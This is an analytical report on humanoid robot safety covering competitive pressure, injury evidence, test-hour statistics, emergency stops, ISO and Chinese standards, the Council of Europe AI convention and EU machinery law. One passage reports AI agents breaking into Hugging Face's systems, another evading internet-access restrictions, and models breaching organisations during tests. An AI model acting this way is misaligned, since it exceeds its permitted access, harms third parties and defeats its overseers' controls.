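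Gruendel's lawyer speaks of a "rush to market" in Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*, and Figure competes with Tesla and several smaller firms. But much of the pressure described in the complaint comes from investors. Kalil reports an allegation that managers blocked protective measures because they would make the robot look less impressive to investors. The September 2025 funding round valued Figure at $39 billion, and the company has forecast more than 200,000 robots at work by 2029, according to Thubron. A company facing such high expectations might hurry even without a close rival.

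In a similar suit over software, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, alleges that it fired him for complaining about the safety of its chatbot Grok, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Kim claims that his supervisor preferred releasing an unsafe model to releasing one that performed poorly, and that Musk had to intervene, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe*. If these allegations are true, the supervisor's own priorities mattered as well as the market, since Musk faced the same competitors and still intervened.

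### Injuries and security flaws

There are no reliable public figures on injuries from humanoid robots, or on recalls of them. NHTSA has required companies to report driverless car crashes since 2021 and publishes the reports, but for humanoids there are mainly videos, news stories and lawsuits. The OECD runs a database of AI incidents, but one of its entries on humanoids, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), is an AI-written summary of Gruendel's suit. It records a claim that a robot could injure someone, so entries like it can't be counted as injuries.

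Videos from 2025 show humanoid robots behaving dangerously. In February, one made by Unitree lurched towards spectators at a festival in China. In May, footage spread online of another Unitree humanoid thrashing about while hanging from a small crane. Such videos prove that a fault can happen, but they don't show how many hours other robots ran without one, or whether the maker had skipped a test that would have found it.

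Security flaws are better documented, because other researchers can reproduce them. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up several Unitree robot models, including two humanoids. The robots shared built-in encryption keys, so an attacker within range could take full control of one, and that robot could then infect others nearby. Shared keys are a well-known mistake that an ordinary security review should catch. The flaw is fairly good evidence that Unitree sold robots without an adequate check, but it doesn't show whether the company was hurrying to beat its rivals or paid little attention to security.

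### Companies that waited

Waymo is the main counterexample to the claim that competition leads to premature release. It began as a Google project in 2009 and did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. It has also published data on its crashes. Kusano and colleagues, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars led to two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

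Neither comparison is fully independent, since Waymo employees co-wrote both. The distance is also too short to draw much of a conclusion about deaths. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause fewer than one over 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since more than doubled its distance. Despite expanding slowly, Waymo still recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

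Still, Waymo had rivals for most of its eleven years of preparation and did not put its cars into service as fast as it could have. It also had Alphabet's money, and a start-up that must raise its next round of funding in eighteen months cannot prepare for that long.

Some developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, held back new models in 2026 while their rivals kept releasing them. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

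This decision came after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. It announced a wider pause in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and reported in August that it had suspended some of its testing and training.

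Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He did not cite an accident, so Meta may have acted before any harm occurred. But he was speaking two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and he used the delay to suggest that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

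These cases show that companies will accept losing some time to their rivals when they are alarmed enough. They are weaker evidence that a company will do so before anything has gone wrong, though GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. Holding back a robot may also be more expensive than holding back software, because a robot maker has to pay for a factory and store the machines, while a software company can leave a finished model on its servers.

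### What 272 experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked experts how much harm they expect from competition between AI developers. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

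The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

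If nothing changed, the experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 on average, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance of a catastrophe from it at 16.6% on average (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), falling to 7% with practical efforts. This was one of the largest reductions for any risk, so the experts may think races are easier to restrain than other dangers. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high starting figure also has more room to fall.

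When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not in the top five. The severity ratings came only from self-described experts on the subject, who may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

There are good reasons not to treat 16.6% as a measured probability. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters did. Some had put themselves forward, and 79% came from Europe or North America. They may also have had different policies in mind when they considered "practical efforts".

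The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states that increases the risk of unsafe releases. Because that definition already assumed that competition makes unsafe releases more likely, the experts judged how much harm such a race would cause, not whether competition shortens testing. The harm scale also suits disasters better than product accidents. A humanoid that killed one person would count as "substantial" harm, the middle level, which also covers accidents with up to 99 casualties. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take races between AI developers seriously, but it adds little to what is known about theme parks and household robots.

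### The missing cases

It is difficult to learn from accidents alone how dangerous hurried launches are, because investigators tend to examine accidents rather than hurried launches that go well. Suppose that 100 robot launches lead to ten accidents, eight of which followed a hurried launch. How strongly this counts against hurrying depends on how many of the 100 launches were hurried.

| | If 50 of the 100 launches were hurried | If 80 of the 100 launches were hurried |
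|---|---|---|
| Accidents after hurried launches | 8 of 50 (16%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Accidents after careful launches | 2 of 50 (4%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

A count of accidents after hurried launches doesn't show whether hurrying raised the risk unless the total number of hurried launches is also known. Suppose that ten of 100 launches led to accidents, and that eight of those ten were hurried. If 50 of the 100 launches were hurried, hurrying made an accident four times as likely, but if 80 were hurried, it made no difference. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for humanoids. Driverless cars are easier to study because their operators record the miles driven without a crash.

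It is just as hard to tell when a delay has succeeded. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may have prevented serious damage, or it may only have cost the company sales, and in either case there is no damage to point to. Likewise, if a robot maker spends six more months on fall tests, its rivals can see the lost sales, but no one can see the injuries that did not happen. How much testing would be enough is an engineering question that no one can answer from a list of past accidents.

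Motives are harder still to observe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated*, searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for mentions of the same 24 risks. Almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics. The researchers note that a company may recognise a risk without disclosing it. A company that had cut its tests to beat a rival would have little reason to say so in an annual report. The sample also left out several leading AI developers because their shares do not trade publicly.

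Companies hold most of the evidence that could settle questions about hurried releases: test plans and the reasons for changing them, records of near misses, and the dates when managers moved up a launch. Outsiders usually see it only after an accident or a dispute. If Gruendel's account is true, a robot nearly hit a person with enough force to cut into steel, and the public learned of it because the company had dismissed the engineer who complained.

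## What it takes to test a robot

A law that only required robot makers to carry out "adequate testing" would be hard to enforce, because a company and an inspector could disagree about what that meant. The law would also have to specify which hazards to test for, where the robot will work, how often it may injure someone, how certain the maker must be that the robot stays within that limit, and which changes to the robot require new tests.

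### From a list of hazards to evidence

Engineers usually assess a machine by listing its hazards, estimating how severe and likely each one is, reducing the risk by design, verifying that the design works, and monitoring the machine after release. A humanoid that restocks shelves in a shop, for example, could fall on a customer, trap a child's finger, catch fire while charging, or obey an intruder who connects over Bluetooth. A hazard missing from the list will probably go untested. Cruise had planned for its cars to pull over after some collisions, but it apparently had not planned for a person being underneath the car.

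Engineers often rank the hazards with failure mode and effects analysis. They score each possible failure for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Kolhar, the test engineer at Figure AI, points out that a catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 1 × 1) gets the same score as a minor failure that is rare and hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10). He recommends methods that do not reduce everything to one number. A rule for robots would likewise need a separate limit for each level of severity, or a maker could offset a severe injury by preventing many minor ones.

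The best way to reduce a risk is usually to remove the hazard. A lighter robot does less damage when it falls, and a gripper with weak motors cannot break a finger even if its software fails. Barriers and sensors are the next best option, and warning labels come last because customers may not read them. Engineers might test the design by pushing the robot while it carries a heavy box, or by letting it fall on a crash-test dummy and measuring the force. The maker can combine the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UN regulations require a safety case for driverless vehicles.

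Some faults are too rare to show up before release, as Waymo found when its cars drove past stopped school buses. To correct such a fault, a maker must know which robots have it and where they are. In November 2026 China's industry ministry proposed giving every new robot a unique product code, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026). A Chinese platform for humanoids had issued codes to more than 28,000 machines by May.

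### How long a robot must run without an injury

Suppose a rule allows at most one serious injury per million hours of operation. If p is the chance of a serious injury in any one hour, the limit is p = 0.000001. A robot at the limit gets through one hour without a serious injury with probability 1 − p, and through n hours with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

The longer a robot runs without a serious injury, the harder it is to believe that its true rate is as high as p. If the maker wants to be confident to a level C, such as 95%, it has to keep going until a robot at the limit would have had only a 1 − C chance (here 5%) of a clean record:

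(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than p serious injuries per hour, the maker needs about 3/p hours of operation without one, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For the humanoid, whose limit is one serious injury per million hours, this means 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 20 hours a day would take 150 days.

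| Confidence | Hours without a serious injury | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 million | 35 days |
| 95% | 3.0 million | 150 days |
| 99% | 4.6 million | 230 days |

If a rule didn't specify the level of confidence, each maker could choose its own. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, reports that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components.

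The size of the fleet matters just as much. A large maker such as Agibot could presumably set aside 1,000 robots for a test, but Leju Robotics shipped fewer than that in the first half of 2026. A start-up with ten prototypes would need 41 years to finish the test. If one serious injury occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly 240 days for the fleet of 1,000.

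A robot also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One exactly at the limit would seriously injure three people on average in 3 million hours, and would have a 5% chance of injuring nobody and passing. A robot with half the permitted rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it would pass 74% of the time. Because a robot fails by seriously injuring someone, testing among people can be dangerous. Testing in an empty warehouse would avoid the danger, but it would show almost nothing about how often the robots injure customers.

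A limit of one serious injury per million hours may not be strict enough. An official at the Chinese industry ministry expected the country to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). If 100,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, the limit would permit 200 serious injuries a year. A limit ten times stricter would require ten times as many test hours, which would take the fleet of 1,000 more than four years.

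Deaths are even harder to rule out than injuries because they are rarer. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars, with miles in place of hours. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. The table shows how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to establish three things with 95% confidence, and how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

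| What the test counts | To show a rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occurs | To measure the true rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% lower than for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
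| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Driverless fleets have grown a lot since 2016, but by January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven only 56.7 million miles without a human driver, about a fifth of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's estimate. Waymo was already carrying passengers for much of that distance. Kalra and Paddock's central conclusion, that a company cannot prove a low death rate by test-driving alone before it releases the car, still holds.

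Human drivers provide a benchmark for self-driving cars, although it changes over time (the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994). No similar figure exists for a humanoid robot in a shop, so regulators would have to decide how many injuries are acceptable, which is partly a political decision.

### Simulation and near misses

To supplement road tests, Kalra and Paddock recommend methods such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios. Simulation lets developers repeat rare events many times. If a shopper stumbles into the humanoid once in 100,000 hours of operation, this would happen about once every 100 hours in a fleet of 1,000 running at the same time. A simulation could repeat the collision thousands of times overnight, with different floors, loads and angles.

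A simulated test is reliable only if the simulator accurately reproduces details such as how a rubber foot slips on wet tiles and how a startled person moves. Testers also have to think of an event before they can simulate it. Kolhar recommends testing robots with the techniques that developers already use to train them, such as random changes to the simulated surroundings. But if the maker trains and tests a robot in the same simulator, the robot could learn a bad habit from an error in the simulator, and the test could miss it.

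Near misses help because they are much more frequent than injuries. Suppose the humanoid falls once in 1,000 hours, somebody is within reach in one of every 50 falls, and one in 20 of those falls causes a serious injury. Multiplying these rates gives one serious injury per million hours. The maker can measure each rate separately, by counting falls, checking the robot's cameras for people nearby and dropping the robot on dummies. The maker needs only 3,000 hours without a fall to show that falls are no more frequent than one in 1,000 hours, and the fleet could complete those hours in three hours of operation.

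This shortcut assumes that the parts do not affect each other. But people may crowd round a robot and bump into it, making falls more likely when somebody is close. If one fall in 10, rather than one in 50, happened within reach of a person, the true injury rate would be five times the estimate. The proportions may also differ between a warehouse and a theme park full of children. A regulator that accepted near-miss data would therefore need to ask where the maker had collected it.

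### Why an emergency stop can be dangerous

Many industrial machines have a red button that cuts the power. An industrial arm bolted to the floor then stops in place, but a humanoid needs power to balance, so it falls. "It can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva told the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples over, its top hits the floor at about 25 kilometres an hour. A robot's head may land more slowly because its joints may bend as it falls, but the robot could still land on a small child.

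The alternative is to keep the power on until the robot has knelt or sat down. This takes time, and it relies on motors, sensors and software, any of which may have failed. A robot that is thrashing because of a software fault may be unable to kneel. China's framework for humanoid standards calls for a safe state after a failure, and Robotics & Automation News gives freezing in place as an example. That may work for a robot with both feet on the ground, but one that freezes mid-step is likely to topple.

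A rule requiring an emergency stop for humanoids would also have to specify what position the robot must reach, how quickly, and which parts must still work after a fault. The maker could, for example, add a separate computer and battery used only to lower the robot to the ground. Another solution is to keep people away from the robot. Agility Robotics has robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory, according to humanoid.guide, but this would hardly work in a shop, where customers need to reach the shelves.

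Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoid robots. This is encouraging, but neither their statement nor the videos of faults can establish an injury rate without the number of hours the robots spent near people.

### When an update changes the robot

The formula for injury-free hours also assumes that the robot stays the same throughout the test. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says the RAND calculation holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If a humanoid maker updated its control software every month, the software would change about five times during a 150-day test, and no single version would complete more than about 600,000 hours.

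With conventional software, engineers can often work out which functions an update affects and retest only those. This is harder when a robot has learned its behaviour from data, because retraining it to open doors may also change how it walks. Kolhar sorts robots into five levels by how they are controlled. At the lowest level, a person operates the robot remotely. At the next, the robot imitates recorded demonstrations and can fail on an unfamiliar floor. Robots at the middle level pause when unsure and learn from a person's correction. Above that, robots learn by trial and error, and at the highest level they often find solutions no person could have demonstrated.

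Kolhar argues that a list of test cases is no longer enough at the highest level, because there are too many possible behaviours to list. He recommends combining large-scale simulation with formal guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that the robot will never do certain things. He adds that if robots in a fleet share what they learn, engineers must also check that an attacker who controls one robot cannot corrupt the others through the shared updates.

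A maker can separate safety functions from learned behaviour so that some test evidence stays valid after a software update. For example, a simple program that never changes could cap the robot's speed and force, whatever the learned software commands. The cap would not prevent falls, because the robot needs quick and forceful movements to balance. A rule on testing would still have to define which updates a maker may install freely and which require new evidence.

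### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of the relevant international standards. They are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The new edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop (ISO, 2025).

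ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, applies outside industry. It dates from 2014, and Kolhar writes that ISO updated it in 2025. That date needs confirmation, because he also mistakenly writes that ISO published 25785-1, the first international safety standard for two-legged robots, in May 2025. ISO (2025) still listed 25785-1 as a working draft on 21 June of that year, and by June 2026 it was only a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote, according to ISO.

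Kolhar may have confused the standard's publication with the start of work on it. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, explains in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are drafting it. Franklin calls the three-year schedule fast for a standard, but humanoid makers release new models much more often than every three years.

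The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Its proposal, on the website of the British standards body BSI, lists the gaps in existing standards that the draft should fill. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, the industrial robot standard does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces.

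But the draft will not cover most of the places where humanoids are now spreading. It applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. For other places, ISO refers to standards such as ISO 13482. The hundreds of Agibot robots at the Chimelong theme parks would be outside the draft's scope. It would also exclude any robot whose speed and direction a person controls remotely.

In February 2026, China's industry ministry published a national framework of standards for humanoid robots. Only one of its six parts concerns safety and ethics. The committee behind it will draft the detailed standards next, according to Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026). Robotics & Automation News writes that the framework "mandates" emergency stops and limits on force, which overstates how binding it is. Much of the framework's purpose is commercial. In Xinhua's *China's first national standard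 system for humanoid robotics*, members of the committee emphasise lower costs and compatible components.

In August 2026 the ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including standards for testing methods, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design, as 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The ethics standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots and prohibit them from encouraging emotional dependence.

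| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Published in 2014; 2025 update according to Kolhar |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026; publication planned for about May 2028 |
| China's national system | Framework for humanoid standards | Published in February 2026 |
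| China's mandatory standards | Nine standards for humanoids | Proposed in December 2026 |

The ministry allows 18 months to draft each mandatory standard, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). If it keeps to that schedule, the Chinese standards will be ready in mid-2028, at about the same time as ISO's. Until then, a maker that wants to prove its humanoid is safe among the public has to rely mainly on ISO 13482 and tests it designs itself.

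### The case for early release

Long testing can also lead to deaths that the product would have prevented. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled what would happen if driverless cars went on sale when they were slightly safer than human drivers, or only once they were nearly perfect. The table shows the two main scenarios.

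| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect (about 90% better) |
| Share of American miles reaches 80% | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. The cars released early also become nearly perfect by 2035, partly because they learn from the extra miles. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures, and early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them.

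This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the futures are not forecasts. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the results depend on the user's assumptions about how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve and how quickly people adopt them. Kalra also had a family connection to the industry, since her husband was president of Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.

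The most doubtful assumption is that anyone could know a new self-driving car is 10% safer than a human driver. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show a 10% lower death rate with the same confidence as in their example of a 20% improvement. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. A company might therefore release a car that it believes is 10% safer than a human driver but is actually 10% more dangerous.

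Such a mistake would kill few people at first if regulators limited the number of cars. If driverless cars drove 1% of American miles, a 10% difference in safety would mean about 37 more or fewer deaths a year. That 1% is about 30 billion miles a year, so the cars would drive the 51 billion miles in less than two years. A limited release can produce evidence that no test before release could. But it works only if somebody outside the company sees the crash data and can stop the release when the results are bad.

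The argument also depends on how the public reacts. Kalra warns that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and she thinks the best time to release is "probably somewhere in between" barely better than average and nearly perfect. The backlash against Cruise mostly hurt Cruise itself, and Waymo carried on. The benefits may also be unevenly shared. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection that fewer deaths overall could still be unacceptable if, for example, more cyclists died.

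The delay in question is usually shorter than the 20 years between 2020 and 2040. The gap between the scenarios averages 26,000 lives per year of delay over that period, so six more months of testing would mean about 13,000 more deaths if they held back every driverless car. That is a serious loss, but it would be much smaller if only one company waited and customers could use its rivals' cars. Waymo's record suggests that a company can build a car much safer than human drivers while expanding slowly, though Waymo needed years of driving on public roads.

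Releasing self-driving cars early is attractive mainly because they could prevent many deaths, which most household robots could not do. Folding laundry by hand injures almost nobody, so a humanoid that takes over the job adds a risk and saves only time. Delaying it by a year would mean some inconvenience for its owner and some lost sales for its maker. The argument for early release is stronger for a robot that does dangerous work. Suppose a care robot prevents five serious injuries per million hours of use by helping frail people out of bed, and causes one by falling. Every million hours of use lost to delay would then mean four more serious injuries, so a rule that demanded a nearly perfect robot would do harm.

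The argument about learning does apply to robots, which will meet situations in real homes that their designers did not think of. But a maker can collect much of this experience before selling to everyone. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies as a step between testing and general sale, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also recommend rules that regulators review and revise as evidence comes in.

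A regulator could first allow the humanoid in the shop to work at night among trained staff. After 300,000 hours without a serious injury, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 100,000 hours in those conditions. The regulator could then allow a limited number of robots during opening hours and require every fall to be reported. The maker would earn money throughout the trial, so it would lose less of the market than if all sales were banned until the 3 million hours were over.

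## How law gets a hold on a multinational company

A regulator that wants to allow a humanoid robot into shops in stages needs legal power over its maker, which may design the robot in one country, build it in another and sell it in fifty more. Governments can get that power by agreeing a treaty and writing it into national law, by setting conditions for sale in their own markets, or by imposing duties that apply to a company wherever it operates.

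### Why a treaty rarely binds a company

Companies do not sign treaties, and international courts can rarely hear cases against them. The International Criminal Court, for example, can try a company's director but not the company. Judges in some countries, including the Netherlands, can apply a treaty directly in a private dispute, but only if its wording is precise enough to decide the case. Most treaties on business require each state to adopt measures, so a company has no new duty until its government passes a law or applies an existing one.

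Deep-sea mining is an exception. A company that wants to mine the ocean floor beyond national waters must sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body. The Authority can suspend or end the contract if the company seriously breaks the rules. It has this power because no state controls that part of the seabed. Shops and theme parks are on some state's territory, so an international robot authority could have similar power only if governments gave up some of their own.

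### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the existing treaty closest to the proposed one. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Governments negotiated the convention for about two years and made trade-offs to reach consensus, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). It opened for signature in September 2024.

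The Council of Europe's convention (2024) applies to AI that may influence "physical or virtual environments", which includes the software in a robot. Each state that joins must have measures to identify and manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include documentation, monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after a significant modification.

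The convention comes close to imposing a duty to test robots before release, but each state decides when testing is appropriate, and it sets no limit on injuries. It also protects human rights rather than consumers. A robot that killed a visitor would raise a right-to-life question, but the convention is better suited to a robot that spies on people than to one that slips and injures someone.

The duties are strictest for public authorities and for companies that act on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs patrol robots for a city. A state must also "address" the risks from other companies, but it may either apply the convention's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) states that such measures may be voluntary and need not involve new legislation. A government might therefore meet its binding duty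 by encouraging robot makers to make a pledge. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, has always held that a treaty on AI should cover private companies.

Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU declared that it would use its AI Act to apply the principles to companies that sell or use AI in the Union.

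National defence is outside the convention, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A four-legged robot that carries equipment for an army would therefore be exempt. Ordinary police work is still covered, so the convention would normally apply to the same model on police patrol. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights. A trial on public roads, like Uber's, would arguably be covered, but a walking trial in a closed laboratory would not.

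The convention's follow-up body is a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. Each state must send it a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect or fine companies. Each state must also set up or designate at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. Any expert who examined a robot maker's tests would therefore work for a national body.

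The convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. The convention would then enter into force after a wait of at least three months. For example, if the final ratification needed came on 15 January 2027, it would enter into force on 1 May.

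Governments may be slow to ratify partly because ratification can require a vote in parliament and new national rules. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) also suggests a more political reason, which is that once the convention is in force, the conference would start to develop shared expectations of what the convention requires. Meanwhile, governments can take credit for signing. Mujib Jimoh, the international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio discusses, calls this "expressive hard law", a binding treaty that so far serves mainly as a signal. Signing still has some legal effect, because signatories must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify it.

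China cannot sign the convention, because only members of the Council of Europe, the EU and the 11 other states that took part in the negotiations may sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council can invite further states, but every party must agree. The convention would therefore affect a Chinese robot maker only when the company sold to a country that had joined and had chosen to apply it to private companies.

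### Selling robots in the European Union

A state can set safety conditions for products sold on its territory without a treaty or the consent of the maker's government. World Trade Organization rules allow this as long as the conditions do not discriminate against foreign goods or restrict trade more than necessary. In the two-maker example, such a law put both companies back on equal terms.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. It requires a maker to assess the hazards of its machine, meet a list of safety requirements, keep a technical file and attach the CE mark. For most machines the maker can certify all this itself. But if a machine's safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", the maker must go to a notified body, a government-authorised testing organisation.

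If a humanoid uses learned software to decide when to stop for a child, the notified body would have to assess that function. If a simple fixed program stops the robot instead, the maker may be able to certify the robot without the notified body, even if learned software controls how it walks. This rewards makers for keeping safety functions separate from learned behaviour, but then nobody outside the company has to check whether the learned software makes the robot fall. Lawyers could also argue about whether software that stops learning before it is sold counts as "self-evolving".

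Outside assessment has its own weakness, because the maker chooses and pays the notified body. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that turned out in 2010 to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP had hidden the silicone from the auditors, who checked its documents and procedures rather than the implants.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the EU Machinery Regulation. They can demand the technical file, take a robot off the market or order a recall, and customs officers can stop a shipment. A maker outside the EU must have an importer or representative inside it whom the authorities can hold responsible. Each member state sets its own fines, so the penalty for the same fault may differ between France and Poland. Losing access to the market may matter more than the fine to a company that hopes to sell across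 Europe.

A maker could also argue that its product falls under other rules, because the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is unclear whether a humanoid that folds laundry at home is a household appliance.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of requirements for some robots. Its rules for high-risk AI cover risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and a company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these rules apply to robots. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 6 May, and Ahmadi and Haas (2026) expected some of its largest effects to be on autonomous machines and robots. The amending law came into force on 27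 July.

The Omnibus removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). A machine maker should therefore not need a separate assessment under the Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission will instead write health and safety requirements for such AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) still lists machinery among the products that must comply with the AI Act by August 2028, but the other three contradict it.

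| EU rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as biometrics and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Requirements for AI in machinery | When the Commission has written them |

A robot may still fall under the AI Act because of how its owner uses it. A robot that identifies visitors by their faces, for example, could count as a high-risk biometric system.

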